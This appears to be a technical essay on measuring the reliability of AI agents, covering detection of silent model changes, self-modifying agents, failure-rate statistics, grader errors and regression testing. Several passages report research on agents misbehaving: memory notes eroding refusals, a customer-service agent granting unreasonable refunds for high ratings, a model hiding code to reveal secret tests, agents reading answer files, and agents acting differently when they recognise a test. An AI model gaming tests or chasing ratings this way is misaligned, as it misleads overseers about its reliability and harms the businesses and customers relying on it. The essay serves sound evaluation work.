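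No ground truth exists for these 37 changes. The team asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The strict threshold also excluded smaller shifts. The survey found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, mostly in the second half of 2025, whereas Ristea and Mavroudis saw OpenAI's fingerprints change constantly the following spring. The two studies cover different months, but a likely explanation is that most new fingerprints reflect server differences that barely affect the probabilities.

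Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log probabilities. A newer method, B3IT, needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. On these prompts, an unchanged model at temperature 0 will sometimes return one token and sometimes the other because of small numerical differences. Even a slight change to the model usually makes one token clearly more likely, so the model returns it every time.

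The approximation used earlier for server load also shows why ties are so useful. At temperature T, it puts the change in probability at about p(1 − p)δ/T, where p is the probability of the first token and δ the shift in the difference between the two scores. The variance of a single draw is p(1 − p). Dividing the square of the change by this variance gives the signal from each draw:

signal = p(1 − p) · δ² / T²

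As T approaches 0, the signal grows without limit if the scores are exactly tied, because p(1 − p) stays at 1/4. If the scores differ at all, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the signal approaches 0. At T = 0.1, the signal is 25δ² for a tie and about 0.005δ² when the scores differ by 1.

To set up B3IT, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps five that got more than one answer. They sample each of the five 50 times as a reference, and later checks need only three samples of each. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using an earlier selection, and found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's switch to the 14-billion-parameter model. A provider that made its server deterministic would probably defeat this method, since the answers would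 stop varying. But a customer could then compare outputs directly.

A third approach compares longer samples of text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a fixed set of prompts in 800 short requests, converts the replies into vectors and compares their distribution with an earlier sample. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and rounded-off weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live endpoints for one Kimi model, almost every check of one hosting company triggered an alarm, while the developer's own endpoint showed no change. According to *KBF* (2026), all three methods are unsuitable for resellers that often switch suppliers, because their endpoints have no stable past behavior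 to compare with.

None of these tests shows whether a change matters for the customer's task. When Stability Monitor raised an alarm about the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The change was real, but it may not have affected anyone's refunds. An alarm is a reason to rerun tests on the agent's own tasks.

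An agent can also change without raising an alarm. A test of the first token can miss a change that only shortens replies, and a provider that recognises the test prompts could serve the old model only for those prompts. The tests also cover only the model's endpoint. Since the changes to Claude Code did not affect the API, a monitor sending "x" to the API would probably have missed them all.

A provider could prove which version of a model gave each answer by running it inside protected hardware that signs the answer together with a code identifying the exact configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis describe this option but note that it needs the provider's cooperation and key-management systems that don't yet exist for AI on a commercial scale.

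### When the agent changes itself

With a self-modifying agent, ordinary work produces new versions. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe this as an update rule, which in the notation used so far is

c(t+1) = F(c(t), R, r)

An agent's decision logic can change between tests if the agent learns from each finished run and the feedback on it. "Your Agent May Misevolve" uses the word "misevolution" for cases where this learning makes the agent worse in ways nobody intended, and reports tests for it in memory, model weights, tools and workflow.

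An agent's memory of earlier tasks can change which requests it refuses. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4% of the harmful coding requests in a safety benchmark. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it failed at many of the requests it no longer refused. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of a longer prompt, but the agent became less safe in either case.

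A second memory experiment used a simulated customer service agent similar to the refund agent. The agent handled 100 rounds of conversation, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. The timing is approximate because one different answer out of ten moves the rate by ten percentage points. Still, a shop that relied on a test at round 50 would have misjudged the agent's safety by round 60.

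An agent's decision logic can change when training updates its weights. Two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters trained on coding problems they had generated themselves. Their safety was tested every ten steps on a benchmark of harmful requests, and their scores fell gradually over 200 steps, even though the training problems contained nothing openly harmful.

In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, a carelessly written tool for unpacking archives is safe with the user's own files, but a malicious archive can make it overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The researchers also offered agents public software with malicious code hidden in it, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of it. The agents presumably had this weakness in judging code from the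 start, but installing the software changes their configuration.

An optimisation program rearranged an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its coding scores. The final workflow made three attempts and combined them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step tended to select the most detailed attempt, which was sometimes the most harmful.

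Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. For problems with memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules. For problems with the weights, they added a short round of safety training. The table's third column shows results from before the agent learned anything, and the fourth shows results from afterwards.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with remedy |
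|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, coding agent | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, constructed cases | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Weights, one 7-billion-parameter model | Safe answers | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

All of these remedies helped, but none restored the original behaviour. A direct instruction to check outside software for danger worked better, raising the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. For self-made tools, the team proposed checking each tool before storing and reusing it, but did not test this. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, using tools that agents had written to guard against risks. On average, over 20% of the new tools contained vulnerabilities. For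 programming tools written by a DeepSeek model, an independent review step cut the share of vulnerable tools from 44.78% to 8.20%, as judged by another language model.

### How far the findings carry over

The original experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Many of the memory results come from 40 cases in which the researchers wrote the agent's past experiences, such as a series of refunds followed by high ratings. A real shop's history would be longer and more mixed. The experiments also mostly measure safety, such as whether an agent refuses harmful requests or acts against a customer's interests. They provide little evidence about ordinary failures, such as refunding the wrong amount. The same notes could make an agent better at its normal work while making it less safe.

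*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports tests of 11 newer models on 40 constructed memory cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe answers in 90% or 100% of cases with the memories, compared with 0% or 10% without them. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four areas, so the effect isn't inevitable. The sales results are harder to interpret because ten of the models already gave unsafe answers in 40% to 80% of cases without memories.

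Telling the newer models to be careful with their memories had mixed results. The warning cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from 100% to 0%, but in customer service they stayed at 100%. Two models got worse in sales by 20 points, though that is only two answers, since each area apparently had ten cases. Warnings about malicious software worked very well for some models and not at all for others. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 94.99% of it without a warning and 2.68% with one, while one ByteDance model stayed at about 89%. A safety instruction that worked on an old model may not work on a new one.

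Other work relies less on invented histories. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a better design, in which agents gather their own experience from tasks while the model stays fixed, and researchers measure safety before and after. *MemEvoBench* (2026) still starts from a constructed memory, but it reports a similar pattern when the test is connected to a more realistic memory system.

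*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies the skills that agents write for themselves after exposure to malicious tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 then caused harm in a new session. Learning made agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. An owner who looks only at task scores could therefore approve an update that made the agent more dangerous. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also warns against treating a gain in capability as evidence of safety.

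Liu and colleagues let agents running in the open-source harness OpenClaw spend 48 hours on a social network for AI agents. Some agents rewrote the files containing their core instructions, but the team's overall finding was that taking part may not have made the agents less safe. The agents stored what they had learned in new text files, logs, Python code, skill files and their core instructions, so a tester who watched only the memory database would have missed many of the changes.

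### The record to keep for every version

A claim like "the refund agent fails 2% of the time" is useful later only if people can tell which agent it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" when the name attached to it still leads to the tested configuration. For most software, a hash makes this possible. It is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

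An agent needs a longer record, because its configuration is spread over several places. A workable one for the refund agent would contain the following:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, full model name, region and account, plus any fingerprint; for a self-hosted model, hashes of the weights, the serving software and the hardware |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, seed, reasoning effort and length limits, including those left at their defaults |
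| Harness | Code version, any experiments switched on, the order of steps, and the rules for timeouts, retries and clearing old text |
| Prompts and documents | Full text of the system prompt, tool descriptions and refund policy |
| Memory | A copy and a hash of every file or database the agent can write to |
| Tools | Version and hash of each tool, who or what wrote it, and a sample reply from each outside service |
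| Endpoint check | Reference results from one of the outside tests, taken on the day of the agent's own test |
| Test | Date, tasks and their mix, state of the order database, number of runs and failures, and the grader's version |

A user who had recorded "reasoning effort: high" could have noticed when Claude Code's default became medium. Listing active experiments shows whether staff and customers are using the same product. The grader needs its own entry because it may also be a hosted model, and if its provider updates it, the measured failure rate can change even though the agent hasn't.

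The harness should calculate the hashes at the start of every run and save them with the trajectory. Checking once a week isn't enough for an agent that writes notes all day. This will produce far more versions than anyone could test, but the shop will at least know which ones it has tested and how many updates have happened since.

Some entries will have to be marked "unknown" because a customer of a hosted model can't see its weights, safety filters or hardware. The customer can only repeat the outside checks and record the results. The record still helps explain why an agent approved a request on Monday and denied it on Tuesday. If the memory hash is different, the configuration has changed, although the new note in memory may not have caused the denial. If every entry matches and the outside checks show no shift, randomness becomes the more likely explanation, but the provider may still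 have changed something.

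## Measuring the failure rate of one fixed version

The shop can test a version any number of times if it has a complete record of it. The tester restores the recorded memory before each run, keeps the model, prompts and tools unchanged, and estimates the failure rate p(c, Q).

### From a requirement to an interval

The shop first has to state its requirement as a probability, because a tester can't check a requirement like "the agent should handle refunds reliably". For example, the shop could require a test to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent makes the wrong decision on fewer than 1% of refund requests when the mix of requests matches last January's. It may also want a separate, stricter limit for far more serious mistakes, such as paying a stranger.

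Next, the tester draws tasks from the operational profile. The simplest way is to sample past tickets at random, replace the customers' details, and restore the order records to their state on the day of each ticket. If disputes are rare but important, the tester can draw extra disputed tickets and then weight the failure rate for each type of ticket by that type's share of real use. Developers also write tasks from imagination or collect ones that the agent once failed. These tasks are good for finding faults, but the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

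The tester then decides, before seeing any results, how many tasks to use and how many times to run each one. A grader marks every run as a pass or a failure. If a developer repairs the agent during the test, the repaired agent is a new version and the count starts again.

A reported failure rate should include a confidence interval. A rate of 2% could mean 1 failure in 50 runs or 200 in 10,000. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 11% in the first case and 1.7% to 2.3% in the second.

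### What a clean test shows

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 runs without a failure. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed |
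|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The bound means that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. So if a team tests 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, it should expect about one of them to pass. The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below 1%.

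One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the shop would then need about 475 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. Requiring zero failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A larger test that allows some failures rejects fewer good agents. With 2,000 runs and a limit of 12 failures, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time passes about 79% of the time, while one that fails 1% of the time passes about 4% of the time.

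An agent that rarely fails on a single run can still fail regularly. If p is the probability of failure on each input, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n (Butler and Finelli, 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). An agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day with a failure rate of 0.1% therefore has a 63% chance of failing at least once each day.

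### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

The rule of three assumes independent runs, each on a newly drawn task. Running 10 tasks 30 times each also makes 300 runs, but it gives much weaker evidence about the failure rate. Suppose 5% of tickets concern presents bought by someone else, and the agent gets all of these wrong and all others right. A random draw of 10 tickets contains none of these about 60% of the time. The tester would then see 300 runs without a failure from an agent with a failure rate of 5%. With 300 different tickets, the chance of missing the problem is about one in five million.

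More generally, let f_i be the probability of failure on task i, and suppose the tester gives each of M tasks K runs. Then

Var(p̂) = V_between / M + V_within / (M · K)

V_between is the variance of f_i from task to task, and V_within is the average of f_i(1 − f_i), the random variation on a single task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails half the time on the other 10% has a failure rate of 5%. The table shows how precisely 1,000 runs measure that rate.

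| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 points |

Even an unlimited number of runs on 100 tasks would leave an error of 1.5 points. The spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between sweeps of the same 500 coding tasks reflects only the second term, the variation between runs. An interval based on that spread alone is therefore too narrow for predicting results on new tasks.

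Still, a new task usually costs more than another run, because someone has to prepare the records and settle the right answer. If a task costs R times as much as a run, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is about

K = √(R · V_within / V_between)

runs per task. For the agent in the table, with tasks that cost 20 times as much as runs, this gives about five.

To calculate the interval, the tester finds the share of failed runs for each task and treats these M shares as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √M. This formula doesn't work when no run fails, because the standard deviation is then zero. In that case the tester can use the rule of three with the number of tasks as n, which is always safe but may be pessimistic.

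### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs are necessary for measuring how evenly an agent performs on one task. Suppose it succeeds in c of n runs. If you pick k of those runs at random, the share of possible picks in which all k succeeded is an unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task, and pass@k works the same way:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The tester then averages over tasks. With four successes in five runs, pass^3 is 4/10, or 0.40. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.51, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. The formulas also require n to be at least k, so five runs per task aren't enough to estimate pass^8 without further assumptions.

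Nor can anyone work out pass^8 from the average success rate. All three agents below succeed on 95% of runs.

| Where the failures fall | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 5% of the time | almost 100% | 66% |
| One task in ten fails half the time | almost 100% | 90% |
| One task in twenty always fails | 95% | 95% |

Pass^8 is the chance of getting the same task right eight times, though people sometimes read it as the chance of serving eight customers in a row correctly. The chance of getting eight different requests right, when they are drawn at random, is 0.95^8, or 66%, for all three agents. The average failure rate therefore matters most to a shop that sees each request once. Pass^k matters more when identical customers ought to get identical treatment, or when the same job runs every night.

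### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, asked how long it would take to test an aircraft's software against a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. On average, a single test system would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 systems running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure.

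They also considered reliability growth models, which predict a repaired program's failure rate from how much it improved after earlier repairs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also found that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that software in the most critical roles usually comes without a rigorous demonstration that it meets them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing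 at its highest safety level while accepting that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

Agents are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a tester can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for real customers. Butler and Finelli accept that very low failure rates may be measurable in slow systems that can be tested much faster than they normally run. If a refund run takes two minutes, 100 copies finish 3,000 runs in an hour and 3 million in about six weeks. But ruling out a failure rate of one in a million also takes about 3 million different tickets, each labeled with the correct verdict, and no shop has that many.

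Combining several agents would solve this problem only if we could show that they fail independently. If three agents each make the wrong decision 1% of the time and the majority decides, independent failures would give a combined failure rate of about 0.03%. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't confirm independence at such low rates, even for programs written by separate teams. Rabanser and colleagues add that language-model agents often share training data and fail in similar ways.

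All these calculations assume that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing, since the rate at each moment must be estimated separately. For an agent that rewrites its notes every day, that much testing is infeasible. A shop that can't tolerate even one huge refund in a million requests should put a hard limit in the payment tool's code, where the limit can be proved to hold.

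### What Princeton measured in 15 models

The most detailed reliability study so far comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. The version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers 15 models (earlier versions cover fewer), released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

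The study divides reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Outcome: average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, new data formats and reworded requests | Accuracy when disturbed / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
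| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations |

Here p̂ is the share of successful runs on one task, confidence ranges from 0 to 1, and a result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent does 1% of the time.

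Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved much less. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows moderate reliability gains on *τ-bench* and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Safety improved, as did calibration (a well-calibrated agent that claims 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time). Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

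On *τ-bench*, confidence scores from most models were also no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A shop that plans to send low-confidence cases to its staff should first check whether its model's scores can identify failures. The most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, although newer models broke the rules less often.

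Most models handled tool faults well, but the test may have been easy. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls. In their published pseudocode, the injector then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the agent would see an error in only about 2% of calls. Rewording the request had a larger effect, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can start a completely different search.

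### A bias in the consistency score

An agent that solves a task in four of five runs has an estimated success rate of p̂ = 0.8, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task that it always solves or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. Until recently, the four-in-five task also scored 0. The old formula, which Princeton's *Methodology* sets out, estimated the variance in a way that gave every mixed result a negative score, which the software then raised to 0. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, and scores from the old formula can't be compared with scores from the new one.

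The corrected score has a bias of its own when the number of runs is small. Consider a task on which the agent succeeds half the time, so that its true consistency is 0. Five runs can't split evenly. There is a 2 in 32 chance that they all agree, which scores 1, a 10 in 32 chance of a four-to-one split, which scores 0.36, and a 20 in 32 chance of a three-to-two split, which scores 0.04. The average is

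(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

In general, K runs give an average score of C + (1 − C)/K, where C is the true consistency. Princeton chose the formula to describe the runs that took place, and it does that correctly. But someone who wants to know how the agent tends to behave should correct it:

C ≈ (K · score − 1) / (K − 1)

The outcome scores on Princeton's tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. After correction, they would range from about 0.44 to 0.84. The order of the models would stay the same, because each model had five runs per task.

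An inaccurate agent can also have a high consistency score. The least accurate of the 15 agents solves 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time.

### Do capable agents need a separate reliability test?

Unless an agent scores 100% on a benchmark, its accuracy doesn't show whether it fails on a fixed set of tasks or unpredictably, or what happens when customers phrase things differently. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate reliability measures would be redundant at 100% accuracy, since an agent that is always right is perfectly consistent, and would be perfectly calibrated if it always claimed to be certain. But they argue that current models are nowhere near 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

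The sceptic has a point about the outcome score, though, because an agent with accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)², however its failures are distributed across tasks. At 95% accuracy the minimum is 0.81, so part of any rise in consistency among very accurate agents will come from accuracy alone. But the three agents with a 95% success rate had pass^8 values of 66%, 90% and 95%, a large difference for a job that has to work every night. Pass^k, or a list of the tasks that fail intermittently, would show this difference more clearly than the consistency score.

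Princeton's results also have wide margins of error. An agent that solved all 26 airline tasks could still fail up to 11% of similar tasks, by the same calculation that gives 1% for 300 tasks. The researchers tried only one harness per benchmark and used a language model to judge safety violations. They also warn that running agents at temperature 0 may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

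### When the grader is wrong

So far the calculations have assumed that every verdict is correct. Suppose the grader fails a share a of good runs and passes a share b of bad ones. The measured failure rate q is then

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time, and the grader marks 2% of good runs as failures and misses 10% of real failures. The measured failure rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported failures will be grading mistakes. A grader that misses failures can also make the agent look more reliable than it is. If it misses 30% of them, 300 runs with no reported failures only show that the failure rate is below about 1.4%. Testers can estimate both error rates by having people regrade random samples of both passes and failures. Many teams only check the failures, so they never find the bad runs that passed.

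After an audit cut *τ-bench*'s airline set from 50 tasks to 26, Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set and the clean one. Accuracy and calibration both improved markedly for all agents on the clean set. Calibration improved because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense, since a wrong key can cause the same correct answer to be marked wrong every time.

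GAIA had some errors that inflated scores and others that lowered them. When the Princeton team checked its harness, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had looked up answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Every task with an Excel file failed because a software component was missing. Princeton has fixed these problems, but anyone comparing scores from different dates should check which version of the harness produced them.

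Sometimes the dispute is about what counts as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and then fits a curve to the model's results. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. METR (2026) found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions in one task to reveal information about the secret tests, and in another extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

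| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle row comes from a report by R&D World, which also quotes METR's conclusion that none of the numbers is a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only sampling error. Changing the grading rule moves the estimate much further, and more runs wouldn't remove that difference. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different tester might have seen a different rate.

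The shop should decide in advance how to score such cases for the refund agent. If the agent reaches the right decision by reading a test file, the run should count as a failure, because real tickets don't come with that file.

### Accepting several correct paths

Strict graders also fail agents for doing the right thing in a different way. *Validating agentic behavior when "correct" isn't deterministic* (Mittal and Sharma, 2026) describes a test on GitHub that passed one day and failed the next, though nobody had changed the code. It failed because a slow network kept a loading screen open for a few extra seconds. The agent waited and finished the job, but its steps no longer matched the script.

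Their method learns which steps matter from 2 to 10 successful runs. It first turns each run into a chain of states, such as screenshots, connected by the agent's actions. It then merges the chains wherever two states are equivalent. Simple image comparisons settle the clear cases, and a language model judges the doubtful ones, ignoring a different timestamp but not a different error message. Finally, it finds the states that lie on every path from the start to a successful end, which compiler designers call dominators. A new run passes if it goes through all the dominators in the right order and ends in the right state, whatever else it does on the way.

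This method would allow the refund agent to ask for a photograph in some runs and not in others, but would require it to look up the order before paying. It would also accept an agent that looks up the order, sends the customer someone else's address and then pays the refund, because extra steps never count against a run. Mittal and Sharma list learning to block known failure paths as future work. Until that is done, the shop needs separate checks for actions that the agent must never take.

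The method's accuracy also depends on the number of examples. Suppose 80% of correct runs include an optional step. Three examples have a 51% chance of all containing it, in which case the method would treat the step as essential and reject one correct run in five. With ten examples, the chance falls to 11%.

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, report a trial with three example runs and 25 test runs. The method separated all 14 failures from the 11 successes. The agent's own reports of success were right 82.2% of the time, but 25 verdicts cannot produce that percentage, so the two results may come from different sets of runs. The method was weaker at explaining failures, and correctly distinguished agent mistakes from product bugs in 9 of 14 cases. All the runs used a single task, an artificial scenario in the VS Code editor, so the perfect score is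 little evidence of how the method would perform on other tasks. The researchers acknowledge the artificial scenario and small samples, and leave a large study for later.

### Agents that recognise a test

A correct grader and a large sample can still give the wrong failure rate if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it fails 1% of the time when it notices signs of a test and 4% of the time otherwise. If it notices such signs in every test task, 10,000 runs will give a precise estimate of 1%. More runs won't correct this error, because it comes from the difference between test conditions and real ones.

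Signs that a task is a test can be easy to overlook. Many GAIA tasks come with attached files, and Princeton's harness gave the agent full file paths that included "gaia-benchmark". Any model that had read about GAIA could have worked out that it was taking a test. Princeton removed the name but gives no figure for how much it had affected the results, so there is no evidence here that any model used the clue.

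A shop's own test may contain similar clues, such as a customer called "Test User", orders that all cost exactly 100 dollars, or a payment tool with "dummy" in its name. After removing them, the tester can run the same tasks in two forms, one with an obvious clue and one without. A difference in failure rates would show that the agent reacts to the clue. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised both forms as tests, or neither. Having the same grader mark a random sample of real tickets also helps, because those contain no staged details.

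## Testing again after a change

Suppose the shop has used ten successive versions of the refund agent, and each completed 300 runs on new tickets without a failure. The 3,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the average failure rate of the ten versions is below about 0.1%. But the shop now uses only the tenth version, and its 300 runs show with the same confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. If the first nine versions never failed and the tenth failed 1% of the time, the average would be 0.1%, and all 3,000 runs would still be clean about one time in twenty.

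### When old evidence carries over

The older runs can count towards the new version if the shop has good reason to think the new version is no worse than the last one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much that belief should add to confidence in the new version. They consider cases such as a nuclear power station replacing a safety system with a new one built for the same job in the same conditions.

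Let p_A be the old system's failure rate, p_B the new system's, and c the assessor's confidence that p_B is no higher than p_A. In the worst case that fits this belief, the new system fails at rate p_A with probability c, and otherwise fails every time. The expected failure rate is therefore at most

E[p_B] ≤ c · p_A + (1 − c) = 1 − (1 − p_A) · c

If the old system fails 0.1% of the time and the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version's worst-case probability of failure is about 10%, so a good record and a favourable opinion alone prove very little. A short test of the new version helps a great deal, because a system that always fails would fail on the first run. The last column of the table applies a formula that Littlewood and colleagues restate from earlier work.

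| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Worst-case expected failure rate, untested | After 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.19% |

After the test, the worst case at 90% confidence is a 10% chance that the new version fails about 0.45% of the time, which is rare enough that it would quite often get through 300 runs without failing. These figures are averages over the assessor's uncertainty, so they aren't comparable with a 95% bound. They also depend on c, which the assessor has to justify without using the 300 runs.

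Littlewood and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses their beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one gets optimistic results, even when the new system is certainly better. Suppose the assessor thought the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. Starting from that belief, 300 clean runs of the new system put its expected failure rate at practically zero, because a system that fails half the time would almost never pass them all. But the improved system might instead be equally likely to be perfect or to fail one run in 300. A system that fails one run in 300 still passes 300 runs 37% of the time, so the expected failure rate after the same test is about 0.09%.

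*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao) extends the method by deriving confidence bounds from such claims of improvement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends it to include doubts about whether test runs are independent. These doubts matter for agents because a provider may store and reuse answers to identical requests or update the model halfway through a test.

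People are often confident in a new version of ordinary software because they know the developers fixed one bug and changed nothing else. Changes to agents rarely have such limited effects. For example, Anthropic's internal tests missed the harm done by a single new instruction in Claude Code. High confidence that an edited prompt is "no worse" therefore requires new evidence.

Some changes can't affect the agent's decisions. If the shop changes how it stores its logs, a tester can replay recorded runs through the new harness and check that the model receives the same text at every step and that the harness handles each output in the same way. If both checks pass, all the old runs still count. When a change affects only some tickets, the shop only has to retest those. For example, if ordinary code adds a new instruction only to tickets marked as disputed, the old runs on undisputed tickets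 remain valid.

### Designing a regression test

Most changes do affect the agent's decisions, so the shop has to compare the two versions. Before the test, it chooses a baseline version, the smallest fall in the success rate that matters (δ), and two acceptable error rates. One is α, the chance of reporting a fall when there is none, and the other is β, the chance of missing a fall of size δ. If s_0 is the old success rate and s_1 = s_0 − δ, each version needs about

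n = (z_α + z_β)² · [s_0(1 − s_0) + s_1(1 − s_1)] / δ²

runs, each on a different ticket. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives this standard formula for agents. With α at 5%, z_α is 1.645, and with β at 20%, z_β is 0.842.

| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 110 |
| 95% to 90% | about 340 |
| 95% to 93% | about 1,740 |
| 99% to 98% | about 1,820 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | about 18,500 |

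Developers often run a much smaller test, find no significant difference and conclude that nothing got worse. With 50 runs per version, the test would miss a fall from 95% to 90% about three times in four. A regression test therefore needs a third result, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail.

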